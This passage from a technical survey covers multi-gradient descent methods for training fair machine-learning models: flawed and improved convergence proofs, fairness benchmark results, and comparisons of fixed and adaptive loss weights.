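The proof follows a combined loss, w f_u + (1 − w) f_f, and adds up its decreases over all steps. This would work if w stayed the same. But the program changes w from w_t to w_{t+1} between steps, which changes the combined loss by

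(w_{t+1} − w_t)(f_u − f_f)

even if the model stays the same. The proof leaves this term out. With losses of 0.60 and 0.05, raising w from 0.2 to 0.9 increases the combined loss by 0.385. An MGDA step with η = 0.01 in the running example lowers each loss by only about 0.006.

Random weights make the omission worse. CR-MOGM's proof requires the changes in the weights to shrink quickly, whereas two independent draws differ by 1/3 on average, however long training has lasted. Positive and negative changes might partly cancel, but Mondal and colleagues do not show that they do.

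The proof also assumes that every update stays well aligned with the current combined gradient, on the grounds that the choice of rule ensures this. Pareto set sampling doesn't ensure it. For example, if the new random update and the previous update are equally long and point in opposite directions, averaging them gives an update of zero.

The fairness loss may not meet the theorem's conditions either, because the theorem requires smooth losses and an absolute difference has a kink at zero. Mondal and colleagues mention a smooth replacement for the absolute value, but the piecewise-linear curve they propose as a stand-in for yes-or-no decisions also has kinks.

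Weaker results are possible. If the program used only MGDA with exact gradients and a suitable step size, the usual proof would give the claimed rate, because each loss falls at every step. Adding a fixed number of other steps would change only the constant, provided each can raise the losses by at most a fixed amount. If the program drew new random weights at every step without blending, the average update would be the gradient of the equally weighted loss. The standard theory of stochastic gradient descent would give a rate of T^(−1/4) for the length, which is slower than the theorem claims. None of these arguments covers a program that switches freely between the rules.

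### Perfect fairness from constant predictions

Mondal and colleagues tested APFEx over ten runs on five datasets. They trained it on gaps in positive rates, gaps in true-positive rates, or both. The table gives the average accuracy:

| Dataset | No fairness loss | Positive rates | True-positive rates | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 83.3% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| COMPAS | 65.1% | 45.8% | 45.8% | 54.2% |
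| German credit | 77.2% | 68.5% | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| Heart disease | 82.2% | 42.4% | 42.4% | 57.6% |
| CelebA | 85.9% | 84.5% | 85.2% | 84.9% |

On the first four datasets, all three versions had gaps of exactly zero in every run. The accuracies suggest that the models made the same prediction for everyone, though Mondal and colleagues present the result as perfect fairness. On COMPAS, the accuracies of 45.8% and 54.2% add up to 100% and have the same spread across runs, as would happen if two versions always predicted one class and the third always predicted the other. The heart disease figures show the same pattern. On Adult, always predicting a low income gives an accuracy of about 76%.

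Even a valid convergence theorem would not rule out this collapse, because a model that makes constant predictions can be Pareto stationary. Mondal and colleagues added a tenth of the prediction loss to the fairness loss, as Padh and colleagues did, but this apparently did not prevent the collapse.

The CelebA results are more convincing. With both fairness losses, the largest gap in positive rates was about 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 20 points without a fairness loss, and accuracy fell by only one point. Padh and colleagues' method came close, with a gap of 3.4 points and 84.2% accuracy.

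## 2026: a faster rate for the mini-batch method

The first two fairness studies to use MGDA both trained with SMG, its mini-batch version, but Liu and Vicente proved rates for SMG only for convex and strongly convex losses. For nonconvex losses, the best bound on R was the T^(−1/4) rate in *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning*. Chen (2026), in *Improved Convergence Rate for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent*, improved this to 1/T, up to a logarithmic factor, with a new proof for the same algorithm.

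### The bound

Chen assumes that each loss is L-smooth and has a lower bound. A mini-batch of B records must give gradients that are correct on average, with a mean squared error of at most σ²/B. The step size η is constant and at most 1/(2L), and the batch at step t, counting from zero, contains at least b(t + 1) records. With two losses, the expected average of R over the first T steps is then at most

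8(f(x₀) − inf f)/(ηT) + 8σ²(1 + log T)/(bT),

where f can be either loss. Without noise, only the first term remains, which is the full-gradient rate with a larger constant.

In the earlier example, L = 2 and the fairness loss starts at 0.05 and cannot go below zero. If η = 1/4, σ² = 1 and b = 32, the bound is 0.0036 after 1,000 steps and 0.00042 after 10,000, which is 8.6 times smaller. At the old rate, ten times as many steps would make the bound only 1.8 times smaller.

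The old proof also required bounded gradients, which Chen's does not. Chen's comparison with earlier work lists one other 1/T rate, from 2024, for a method that adjusts its batch size during training. But the proof of that rate assumes that the weights are a Lipschitz function of the gradients, which is false in general, and it does not bound the total number of gradients the method must compute.

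### The proof

For one of the losses, let q be its mini-batch gradient, g its gradient on all the training data, and e = q − g the error. SMG steps against v, the shortest weighted average of the two mini-batch gradients. The nearest-point argument for exact MGDA works for any pair of vectors, so it also holds for this pair:

q · v ≥ ‖v‖².

A step against v therefore lowers both losses on the mini-batch, to first order. To find out what the step does on the full data, write g · v = q · v − e · v. Young's inequality limits the error term to e · v ≤ ½‖e‖² + ½‖v‖², which is a rearrangement of the fact that ‖e − v‖² cannot be negative. This gives

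g · v ≥ ½‖v‖² − ½‖e‖².

Next, put the step −ηv into the smoothness inequality. Because η is at most 1/(2L), the curvature term uses up no more than half of the guaranteed progress:

f(x_{t+1}) ≤ f(x_t) − (η/4)‖v‖² + (η/2)‖e‖².

This inequality contains the length of the mini-batch vector v, but the theorem is about R, which depends on the full gradients. Chen connects the two with a lemma showing that the length of the shortest weighted average of the gradients changes no faster than the gradients do.

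The lemma has a short proof. Take the weights that give the shortest average of the mini-batch gradients and apply them to the full gradients. The result is longer than v by at most E, where E² is the sum of the two squared gradient errors. The shortest average of the full gradients can only be shorter still, so

√R ≤ ‖v‖ + E.

Swapping the two pairs of gradients gives the same limit in the other direction. Squaring the inequality gives R ≤ 2‖v‖² + 2E², and using this to replace ‖v‖² gives

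f(x_{t+1}) ≤ f(x_t) − (η/8)R_t + (η/4)E² + (η/2)‖e‖².

With a batch of B_t records, the two error terms together average at most ησ²/B_t. Summing over T steps cancels the intermediate losses, as in the full-gradient proof. The expected average of R is therefore at most 8(f(x₀) − inf f)/(ηT) plus 8σ² times the average of 1/B_t. If B_t = b(t + 1), the values of 1/B_t sum to at most (1 + log T)/b, which gives Chen's bound.

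This proof uses only the size of the errors, not the assumption that they average to zero. Chen does not point this out, but it is useful for fairness losses such as the squared covariance, whose mini-batch gradient is biased. If the features and parameters stay within a bounded region, the mean squared error of that gradient still shrinks like 1/B, so the same bound holds with a suitable σ².

### Where the old proof lost its rate

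The length of v is much more stable than v itself. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), the shortest weighted average is (1, 0), which puts all the weight on the first gradient. If the second gradient then shifts by only 0.01, to (0.99, 0.1), the shortest average becomes about (0.99, 0.10), with almost all the weight on the second gradient. This moves v by about 0.1, ten times as far as the gradient moved, but shortens it by only 0.005.

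The ratio has no upper limit. With gradients of (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), changing the second to (0.9999, 0.01) shifts it by 0.0001 but moves the shortest average by about 0.01, 100 times as far. In both cases the shortest average moves by roughly the square root of the change in the gradient. A function is called 1/2-Hölder continuous if its change is at most a constant times the square root of the change in its input. Huang and Chen prove that 1/2-Hölder continuity is the strongest general guarantee for the MGDA direction when the gradients are bounded.

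The proof in *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* compared v with the exact MGDA vector v*, using

g · v = g · v* + g · (v − v*).

The first part is at least R. The second can be as low as −‖g‖‖v − v*‖, so the old proof needed bounded gradients. The distance between v and v* can be proportional to √E, and E is typically around σ/√B, so the error term in the old proof shrinks only as B^(−1/4). In Chen's proof, it shrinks as 1/B. With σ and the constants set to 1, a batch of 10,000 records gives an error term of 0.1 in the old proof and 0.0001 in Chen's.

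Chen also tightened the old proof in two other places, removing a logarithm and allowing a larger step size. Neither change improved the exponent, so the comparison of directions had been limiting it.

*Three-Way Trade-Off* already contains essentially the same inequality as the new lemma, but uses it to compare the training data with the whole population when bounding generalization error. Chen, who was also first author on that paper, now uses it to compare a mini-batch with the training data.

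### The cost in records

SMG's batches grow at every step, so a rate per step makes the method look faster than a rate per record does. Chen does not convert the SMG rate into records. Batches of size b(t + 1) use about bT²/2 records over T steps. If N is the total number of records processed, counting repeats, then T is about √(2N/b), and a bound of order 1/T is of order N^(−1/2), again up to a logarithm. Gradient descent on a fixed-weight sum reaches this rate with small batches of constant size, as do several of the earlier repairs.

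Other batch schedules do no better. The same calculation for batches that grow like a power of t gives:

| Batch size at step t | Bound on R after T steps | Bound on R after N records |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Does not go to zero | Does not go to zero |
| Grows like √t | T^(−1/2) | N^(−1/3) |
| Grows like t | 1/T, with a logarithm | N^(−1/2), with a logarithm |
| Grows like t² | 1/T | N^(−1/3) |

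If the batches grow too slowly, noise dominates the bound, and if they grow too fast, the extra records no longer help. If T is known in advance, every step can instead use T records, which removes the logarithm but requires about T² records in total.

With constant batches, a smaller step size doesn't help either. In ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the noise term is proportional to η² and the progress to η, so small steps let the noise average out. In Chen's inequality, both are proportional to η because v depends on the errors. Zhou and colleagues' two-parameter example shows that the method itself has this limitation, not just the proof. In that example, SMG's average movement stops at a point where R is about 1.2, whatever the step size.

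A computer with many processors can work on the records in a large batch in parallel. A thousand steps with growing batches may therefore finish sooner than a million steps with small batches, even if the total number of records is similar.

### Which model and which data

The theorem bounds an average of R over all T models. The best model is at least as good as this average, but finding it would require computing R on the full training data for every model. Chen's version of SMG therefore returns a model chosen at random, with equal probability for each when the step size is constant. By Markov's inequality, the probability that this model's R is more than ten times the bound is at most 10%. The theorem does not cover the models programmers usually keep, which are the last one or the one that does best on validation data.

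Here too, R refers to the training data, not to future applicants. *Three-Way Trade-Off* tested longer training with MoDo on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using three losses and ten random seeds. More steps brought the model closer to Pareto stationarity on the training data but increased the gap between training and test results.

Li, Wang and Xiaojun Chen (2026) address this limit for a related method in *An Adaptive Projected-Gradient Algorithm for Sample-Average Approximations of Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization*. They first bound a measure of Pareto stationarity on a fixed sample. They then show that, as the sample grows, models for which this measure vanishes lead to Pareto-stationary points of the population problem. For parameters in a closed and bounded region, they also give a bound for finite samples.

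SMG allows a simpler argument if the program uses each record only once, though this extension is not in Chen's paper. Each batch is then a fresh sample from the population, and every step of the proof holds with the population's gradients in place of the training data's. With a million records and b = 32, one pass gives about 250 steps. With the same values of L, η and σ² as before, the bound on the population's average R is 0.013. A single pass of stochastic gradient descent with fixed weights has a bound of the same order, so this bound is not an advantage of changing the weights.

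### Constant batches with tracked gradients

Chen applies the same lemma to MoCo, the gradient-tracking method of Fernando and colleagues. Chen's version drops the penalty on the weights and computes the exact MGDA weights from the tracked gradients, instead of adjusting the weights a little at each step.

Chen proves that the expected R shrinks at a rate of T^(−1/2) when the batch size is constant, without assuming bounded losses or gradients. The best earlier bound for MoCo without assuming bounded losses was T^(−1/8). Chen's proof uses the sum of a loss and a multiple of the squared tracking error. A step may temporarily increase the tracking error, because updating the model changes the gradients, but the decrease in the loss offsets this if the steps are small enough.

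With two losses, the step size η can be at most about 0.14β/L, where β is the fraction by which the tracked gradients move towards the gradients of the newest mini-batch. Both η and β shrink like T^(−1/2). Unlike the SMG proof, this proof requires mini-batch gradients to be correct on average, and those of the squared covariance are not.

MoCo+, a 2024 variant, reduces the lag in the tracked gradients. It computes each new mini-batch's gradients twice, at the old and the new parameters:

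new tracked gradient = q(new) + (1 − γ)(old tracked gradient − q(old)).

Here γ is a small number that shrinks during training. The difference q(new) − q(old) adjusts the old estimate to account for the model's latest update. Both q's come from the same batch, so much of their noise cancels in the difference. With exact weights, the expected R shrinks like T^(−2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. This matches the earlier rate for MoCo+ and the rate for the same technique with a single loss.

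To compare the methods, set all constants to 1 and ignore logarithms. Suppose the target is R = 0.001, SMG starts with a batch of one record, and the other two use one record per step:

| Method | Steps | Gradients computed for each loss |
|---|---|---|
| SMG, growing batches | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| MoCo, exact weights | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| MoCo+, exact weights | 32,000 | 63,000 |

SMG and MoCo have the same exponent when measured in records, so the constants could easily determine which is faster. MoCo+ has a better exponent, but its proof requires the loss to be smooth on every mini-batch, not just on the full data.

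### A proof from a homework file

In spring 2026, Chen was preparing homework for a graduate course on multi-objective machine learning at the University of Rochester. In one problem, students had to prove that the MGDA direction is 1/2-Hölder continuous in the model's parameters and that its length is Lipschitz continuous. In the next, they had to prove that SMG with growing batches converges and state the rate.

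Chen gave the problems to ChatGPT 5.4 with the prompt "create homework3 solutions and modify this tex file with completed solutions", expecting an argument from the existing literature. ChatGPT instead obtained the faster rate by combining common descent on the mini-batch with the continuity of the length. Chen checked, corrected and reorganized the proof. A later model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, helped derive the results for MoCo and MoCo+.

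In the homework, the problem about the length came just before the one about convergence, which was a strong hint. Chen acknowledges that this may have helped. But the hint was about changes in the model's parameters, and the proof requires the version for changes in the gradients.

Chen also examined six student submissions, five of which named the AI model used. Two used the same approach as the new proof. One, written with Gemini Pro, proved the full 1/T rate, and the other, written with ChatGPT 5.4, did not finish calculating the rate. The remaining four had gaps or errors. One assumed without justification that the MGDA direction is Lipschitz continuous, and another applied the common-descent inequality for exact gradients to a mini-batch update. Chen notes that six submissions are too few to compare the AI models.

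### Fixed weights when the gradients nearly coincide

Huang and Chen take a different approach to the unstable direction. Their method, MoRe, short for multi-objective regularity-aware, checks at each step whether the MGDA weights are well determined. With two losses, it uses MGDA if

½‖q_u − q_f‖² ≥ μ,

where q_u and q_f are the mini-batch gradients and μ is a threshold. Otherwise it combines the gradients with fixed weights.

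The test measures the curvature of the parabola that MGDA minimizes to find the weight. If the gradients nearly coincide, the parabola is almost flat and a little noise can move its lowest point far. This happened with the gradients (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), for which the left side of the test is 0.005. With a threshold of 0.01, MoRe would use fixed weights. If the weights were equal, changing the second gradient to (0.99, 0.1) would move the update by only 0.005 instead of 0.1.

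In the running example, where the gradients are (4, 0) and (−1, 1), the left side is 13, so MoRe would use MGDA unless the threshold were very high. In general, MoRe rarely replaces MGDA with fixed weights when MGDA is most needed. If the gradients conflict, ½‖q_u − q_f‖² is greater than half the sum of their squared lengths. MoRe then uses fixed weights only if the shorter gradient's squared length is below μ, in which case R on the mini-batch is also below μ. If the gradients don't conflict, no weighted average of them raises either mini-batch loss to first order.

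Huang and Chen proved a rate of T^(−1/2) in July 2026 and improved it to 1/T, up to a logarithmic factor, in October. Chen's lemma gives one way to explain why the threshold need not affect the rate. The argument uses the sum of the losses weighted by MoRe's fixed weights. An MGDA step lowers both losses, apart from noise, so it also lowers this sum. A fixed-weight step uses the sum's own mini-batch gradient, which is at least as long as the shortest weighted average of the two losses' mini-batch gradients. Both kinds of step satisfy the same inequality, and when the inequalities are added over T steps, the sum's intermediate values cancel. Plain SMG has the same rate, so switching to fixed weights does not speed up convergence in theory.

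MoRe also has a guarantee about the direction of each step, but only for two losses. The expected squared distance between its update and the exact MGDA vector is at most

4√2 ℓσ/√B + 6σ²/B + 6μ,

where ℓ limits the combined length of the two gradients. If the batches grow like t and μ shrinks like 1/√t, this bound also shrinks like 1/√t. *Three-Way Trade-Off* had proved a similar rate for SMG, but only for an average over all steps.

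The guarantee is loose. Suppose neither gradient is longer than 1, σ is 1, the batch has 10,000 records and μ is 0.01. The bound is then 0.14, which allows a typical distance of 0.37 between two vectors that cannot be longer than 1. The threshold contributes 0.06 of this. If the program always used MGDA, the bound would have only the first term, 0.08, so it does not favor switching to fixed weights. Switching still makes the update less erratic when the gradients nearly coincide and, with many losses, saves some computation by not solving for the weights.

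The switch could have a benefit for fairness training that Huang and Chen do not discuss. In the four-applicant example, with every parameter at zero, the utility gradient is (0, −0.5, 0) and the fairness gradient is zero, so MGDA never changes the parameters. The left side of MoRe's test is 0.125. With full gradients and a constant threshold above 0.125, MoRe would use fixed weights and begin to learn, but with a lower threshold its parameters would stay at zero.

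Huang and Chen tested MoRe on Office-Home, a collection of images in four styles with 65 kinds of object in each. Recognizing the objects in each style is a separate task, so the test involves four accuracy losses and no fairness loss. The July version of the paper gives these accuracies, along with the average shortfall relative to separate models:

| Image style | Separate models | CAGrad | MoCo | MoDo | MoRe |
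|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 66.86% | 63.75% | 64.14% | 65.50% | 66.79% |
| Clipart | 82.02% | 75.94% | 79.85% | 79.44% | 80.17% |
| Product | 91.38% | 89.08% | 89.62% | 89.72% | 88.45% |
| Real-World | 81.24% | 78.27% | 79.57% | 79.65% | 81.84% |
| Average shortfall | 0% | 4.56% | 2.68% | 2.58% | 1.21% |

MoRe was the most accurate of the four combined methods on every style except Product, where it was the least accurate. Its lead over MoDo is probably smaller than the last row shows, because that row lists MoDo's average shortfall as 2.58%, while MoDo's four accuracies give 2.24%. The July table does not report variation between runs. It also omits plain SMG and fixed weights, the two methods that MoRe switches between, so it cannot show whether switching caused the gain.

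## 2022 to 2026: do changing weights beat fixed ones?

Convergence theory gives little reason to change the weights during training, because a fixed-weight sum also reaches a Pareto-stationary point, and at the same rate per record. The case for changing them therefore depends on whether doing so produces better models. Two large studies tested this in multi-task learning in 2022, and neither found an advantage.

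*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) tested a plain sum of the losses, each with a weight of 1. With the regularization and stabilization techniques normally used for a single task, this sum matched or beat the specialized rules on popular benchmarks in supervised and reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that many of these rules work partly as regularizers. If so, a rule can beat an unregularized sum for reasons that have little to do with conflicting gradients.

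In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) ran large experiments on language and vision tasks and found that ordinary training on a weighted average of the losses could match anything the specialized rules achieved.

Neither study included a fairness loss, so the results may not apply to training where one loss can start at its minimum. Wang and Chen (2026) still describe the evidence on the two approaches as mixed.

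### Trade-offs that fixed weights miss

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) replied with theory in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*. They showed that, for linear multi-task models, fixed weights cannot in general reach every point on the Pareto front.

A standard test problem, which *PSMGD* uses with any number of parameters, shows how this can happen. With one parameter x, the two losses are

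f₁ = 1 − exp(−(x − 1)²) and f₂ = 1 − exp(−(x + 1)²).

Every x from −1 to 1 is Pareto optimal, because increasing x lowers f₁ and raises f₂. At x = 1, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 0.98, and at x = 0 both are 0.63.

Now train on w f₁ + (1 − w) f₂. The slope of this sum is zero where

w/(1 − w) = e^(−4x) (1 + x)/(1 − x).

Such a point is a minimum only if the right-hand side increases with x. This requires 2/(1 − x²) to exceed 4, so x must be above 0.71 or below −0.71. Gradient descent therefore converges, for any weights, to a model with one loss of at most about 0.08 and the other of at least about 0.95.

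In ten runs with random weights, fixed-weight training reached only two points, each of which did poorly on one of the losses. MGDA found models between these two, but which ones it found depended on the random starting points, not on the user.

Convex losses do not have this problem. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, restate that if all the losses are convex and at least one is strictly convex, every Pareto-optimal model minimizes some weighted sum of the losses or is a limit of such minimizers. A linear model trained with the squared covariance and a logistic loss meets this condition if the logistic loss includes a small penalty on large parameters.

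### Predicting benefits and sharing out care

Wang and Chen ran the most direct comparison that includes fairness. Their model predicts how much each person would benefit from one unit of a resource, such as medical care. A second program then uses the predictions to divide a limited budget. Training has three losses:

- Prediction error is the mean squared error of the predicted benefits.
- Prediction disparity is the average distance between each group's error and the mean of the groups' errors. With two groups, this is half the difference between their errors.
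- Decision regret is how far the resulting allocation falls short of the best possible one, according to a score that favors people who would otherwise get little.

The parameter α controls how strongly the score favors people who benefit least. At α = 2, the score is minus the sum of 1/u over all people, where u is a person's total benefit. Suppose two patients benefit by 4 and 16 per unit, each unit costs the same, and the budget covers three units. The best allocation gives the first patient two units and the second one unit, for benefits of 8 and 16 and a score of −0.188. If the model predicts equal benefits, each patient gets 1.5 units, for benefits of 6 and 24 and a score of −0.208. The regret is the difference between the scores, 0.021, or 11% of the size of the best score.

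Wang and Chen designed the score to compare groups, but they note that at α = 2 it equals a score that ignores groups. So in their main results, only the prediction disparity uses race.

The healthcare test used records of 48,784 patients, 11.4% of whom were Black. Wang and Chen constructed each patient's benefit from the number of chronic conditions and the avoidable medical costs. The second test used synthetic data with three resources and two equal-sized groups, one of which had lower and noisier benefits. They tried linear models and neural networks with two hidden layers of 16 or 64 units.

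They compared fixed weights with MGDA, PCGrad (which removes the conflicting part of each gradient) and Nash-MTL. Nash-MTL is Ban and Ji's rule with its parameter set to 1, so it doesn't depend on the losses' units.

The table shows results at α = 2, averaged over five runs. Each cell lists regret as a share of the best score, then prediction disparity, then prediction error. Lower is better for all three.

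| Training | Healthcare, linear | Healthcare, 64 units | Synthetic, 16 units | Synthetic, 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 0.193, 29.5, 136.5 | 0.139, 21.2, 118.9 | 0.248, 0.222, 1.063 | 0.215, 0.228, 0.953 |
| Fixed weights of 1 | 0.131, 34.1, 175.5 | 0.130, 25.3, 126.8 | 0.228, 0.171, 1.530 | 0.215, 0.113, 1.140 |
| PCGrad | 0.216, 63.7, 306.6 | 0.130, 24.8, 136.0 | 0.216, 0.120, 1.082 | 0.211, 0.126, 1.040 |
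| Nash-MTL | 0.172, 76.7, 298.4 | 0.129, 25.8, 126.4 | 0.216, 0.225, 0.999 | 0.209, 0.230, 0.963 |
| MGDA | 0.218, 67.5, 313.6 | 0.134, 28.1, 134.2 | 0.431, 0.129, 1.864 | 0.238, 0.098, 1.122 |

Wang and Chen judge fixed weights, PCGrad and Nash-MTL comparable with the larger network. The rules differ more with simpler models, but which one does better varies.

For the linear healthcare model, fixed weights beat all three dynamic rules on every measure, by much more than the variation between runs. The same type of model could do better on all three losses at once, so the dynamic rules did not just reach a different trade-off. Their prediction errors were around 300, worse than the 249 from predicting the training average for every patient.

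On the synthetic data with the small network, PCGrad did better than fixed weights of 1 on all three measures, and Wang and Chen single it out for its balance. However, the averages vary a lot between runs, and the paper does not report differences within the same run. Wang and Chen also did not try fixed weights above 1, although raising the weight on prediction error from 0.1 to 1 cut the error from 1.97 to 1.53 and the disparity from 0.28 to 0.17. A larger weight might have closed much of the gap with PCGrad.

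Nash-MTL had the lowest regret on the synthetic data with the larger network but barely improved fairness. When the groups differed most, its disparity was 0.302, compared with 0.311 for training on prediction error alone. Fixed weights, PCGrad and MGDA all reached about 0.14. The lower figure of 0.103 came from a hybrid rule, which keeps a fixed weight on the disparity and changes only how it combines the other two gradients. For every method that included regret, Wang and Chen chose the learning rate and stopping point by regret on validation data, without considering fairness.

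### When the size of a loss changes

The strongest evidence for changing weights comes from Wang and Chen's healthcare results at α = 4, with the larger network. Fixed weights gave a disparity of 109.1 and a prediction error of 377.9, exactly the same as training on regret alone. Raising the weight on prediction error from 0.1 to 1 made no difference. The regret loss was apparently so large that weights of up to 1 on the other losses had no effect.

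Nash-MTL adjusted without retuning, with a disparity of 24.4 and a prediction error of 139.1. Its average regret was also lower than with fixed weights, at 27.4 against 32.4. PCGrad's results were similar. A user who tuned a fixed-weight sum for α = 2 and later moved to α = 4 would have to search for new weights, which Nash-MTL would not require.

MGDA adapted less well. At α = 0.5, its disparity was 105.8 and its prediction error 380.1, almost the same as with regret-only training. Fixed weights of 1 gave a disparity of 20.1, a prediction error of 120.3 and a lower regret. One likely reason is that the regret gradient is short at α = 0.5, so MGDA gives it most of the weight. Wang and Chen do not report normalizing the losses first, which Milojković and colleagues did.

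Wang and Chen also prove a bound on a fixed-weight model's excess loss on new data. It shrinks like √(q/N), where q is the number of parameters and N is the number of training instances. They point out that the bound is uninformative once q exceeds N. The healthcare test had 50 training instances, each a set of 5,000 patients, while even the linear model had a parameter for each of 147 features. The bound therefore does not explain the healthcare results. The paper has no corresponding bound for the dynamic rules.

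### Setting thresholds after training

A lender can also leave fairness out of training. It trains a model for accuracy, uses it to estimate each applicant's probability of repaying, and then sets a separate approval threshold for each group. *Fairness vs Performance* compares this approach with PF-SMG, the method that Liu and Vicente used to find a list of trade-offs on the Adult dataset.

Thresholds work well for demographic parity because the most accurate way to reach any given approval rate within a group is to approve the people most likely to repay. Suppose the lender approves an applicant with a 40% chance of repaying and rejects another from the same group with a 70% chance. The expected number of correct decisions is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Swapping the two decisions raises it to 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 and leaves the group's approval rate unchanged. The paper proves a more general theorem, which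 covers many fairness measures and every possible decision rule. If the probabilities are exact and the lender can treat groups separately, every Pareto-optimal rule uses a threshold for each group.

The researchers trained logistic regression on 5,000 records from Adult, without gender as an input. They tried 100 thresholds for men and 100 for women, and measured all 10,000 combinations on 40,222 other records. PF-SMG used the same split, also without gender as an input. Both fronts show accuracy against the gap in rates of high-income predictions, so they compare actual decisions rather than the smooth losses used in training.

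The threshold front was clearly better. This could be partly because the thresholds use gender when making decisions, which PF-SMG cannot do. But PF-SMG was also less accurate at the end of the front where fairness plays no role. The best threshold there is 0.5 for everyone, so knowing a person's gender doesn't help. This suggests that PF-SMG had not fully minimized the utility loss.

PF-SMG also came close to using different thresholds for men and women. At a gap of 5 percentage points, its model approved women at lower estimated probabilities than men, presumably by using features that correlate with gender.

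The test slightly favors the researchers' method, because they picked the best threshold pairs on the same records they used to measure them. They also judged how sharp PF-SMG's thresholds were using probabilities from their own logistic regression. Any other model's thresholds would look blurred by that standard, although PF-SMG's lower accuracy is a real difference. The test did not include fixed weights, so it cannot show whether the shortfall comes from PF-SMG's changing weights or from training with a fairness loss in general.

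Separate thresholds also require the lender to know each applicant's group, and the law may forbid using that information. The theorem covers only one fairness score at a time, so it does not apply to equalized odds, which compares two rates.

For some fairness measures, a Pareto-optimal rule can prefer people with lower probabilities. In the paper's example, a treatment saves patients who have a disease and harms those who don't. When fairness was scored by the difference in average benefit between two synthetic groups, most of the Pareto front consisted of rules that selected the less likely cases in one group. A training method that gets closer to such a front would also get closer to rules that many people would consider unfair.

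### Learning the weights on each group

Tanji and colleagues keep the weighted sum but have the program search for its weights. Their method is BADR, short for bilevel adaptive rescalarization. Its losses are the average prediction losses of the groups, F₁, F₂ and so on, and its weights λ are non-negative and sum to one. The search has two levels:

- The lower level trains the model that minimizes λ₁F₁ + λ₂F₂ + … for the current weights.
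- The upper level changes the weights to make that model as fair as possible by a measure the user chooses, such as demographic parity.

This gives Pareto optimality a different meaning. In earlier sections, the two losses were utility and fairness. Here a model is Pareto optimal if no other model lowers one group's loss without raising another's. Suppose four models have these losses for two groups of equal size:

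| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Average loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |

If the two aims are a low average loss and a small gap, model D is Pareto optimal because it has the smallest gap. But it is worse for both groups than any other model. BADR would exclude D and choose C. A user who insists on a gap of zero would need a different method.

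This kind of inefficiency occurs in practice. Tanji and colleagues trained logistic regression on three samples of US employment data with a fairness penalty of varying strength. Many of the resulting models were far from the Pareto front for men's and women's losses, so other models would have had lower losses for both. Recomputing the weights on the utility and fairness losses at each step would not rule this out, because a model like D is still Pareto optimal for utility and fairness.

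To update the group weights, BADR estimates how the trained model would respond to a change in them. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted loss. The program keeps an estimate of the vector v that solves Hv = −∇Fair, where Fair is the chosen unfairness measure. If the weight on group a rises slightly, the unfairness of the retrained model changes at the rate ∇F_a · v. The program takes a gradient step on the weights and then adjusts them so that they are non-negative and sum to one.

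In the earlier example, the losses are half the squared distances to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a model at (0.6, 0). Suppose each loss belongs to a different group and the unfairness is the squared difference between the losses, which is 4x² at (x, 0). Then H is the identity matrix, ∇Fair is (4.8, 0) and v is (−4.8, 0), so the two rates are 1.92 and −7.68. A step of size 0.05, followed by the adjustment, changes the weights to 0.56 and 0.44, closer to the best weights, which are 0.5 each.

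BADR updates the model, v and the weights together at every training step. Tanji and colleagues prove that the average of a combined measure over T steps shrinks at a rate of 1/T. One part of the measure is the squared distance between the current model and the minimizer of the current weighted loss. The other is the squared length of a gradient that shows whether changing the weights could still reduce unfairness.

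The proof requires the weighted loss to be strongly convex. This holds for logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters if the data are bounded, but generally not for neural networks. Even for logistic regression, the theorem does not guarantee that BADR finds the fairest model on the front. When Tanji and colleagues plotted unfairness against the weights, they found several local minima, and BADR can stop at any of them. With mini-batches, the bound also includes a noise term that shrinks only as the batches grow.

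The experiments compared BADR with other ways of choosing group weights, with men and women as the two groups. The classification results are averages over 102 samples of US census data, and the regression results cover four datasets. For classification, the unfairness measure compares predictions for people in different groups who have similar outcomes. For regression, it measures violations of demographic parity.

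| Method | Classification: accuracy | Unfairness | Regression: error | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADR | 76.3% | 0.295 | 2.56 | 0.87 |
| Equal group weights | 76.4% | 0.343 | 2.51 | 1.10 |
| More weight on smaller groups | 76.3% | 0.347 | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| Lowest loss for the worst-off group | 76.3% | 0.337 | 2.53 | 1.07 |
| Fairest model trained on one group | 75.9% | 0.318 | 2.68 | 1.02 |

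BADR reduced unfairness by 14% in classification and 21% in regression compared with equal weights, with little effect on accuracy. Some advantage is expected, because BADR is the only method in the table that adjusts its weights to improve the reported measure. The table does not include a fairness penalty or MGDA.

If BADR converges, its final model minimizes a fixed-weight sum of the group losses. BADR is therefore a way to tune fixed weights automatically rather than an alternative to them. With two groups, a programmer could instead try a range of values for the one free weight. BADR becomes more useful as the number of groups grows. Tanji and colleagues tested versions of it with up to 36 groups.

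### What separate gradients cost

A fixed-weight sum needs one backward pass per step, however many losses it contains. MGDA and PCGrad need one for each loss and must hold all the gradients in memory to compare them. For a model with a billion parameters stored at four bytes each, every additional gradient takes 4 gigabytes. MoCo's tracked gradients take another 8 gigabytes for two losses.

*PSMGD* proposes periodic stochastic multi-gradient descent, a version of MGDA that needs less computation. The method computes new MGDA weights only once every K steps and mixes them into a running average, as CR-MOGM does. In each step between, it reuses the old weights and needs only one backward pass on the weighted loss.

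With two losses, this takes (K + 1)/K backward passes per step on average. The next table converts this into computing time, assuming that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass and that nothing else takes much time:

| Method | Backward passes per step | Time relative to fixed weights |
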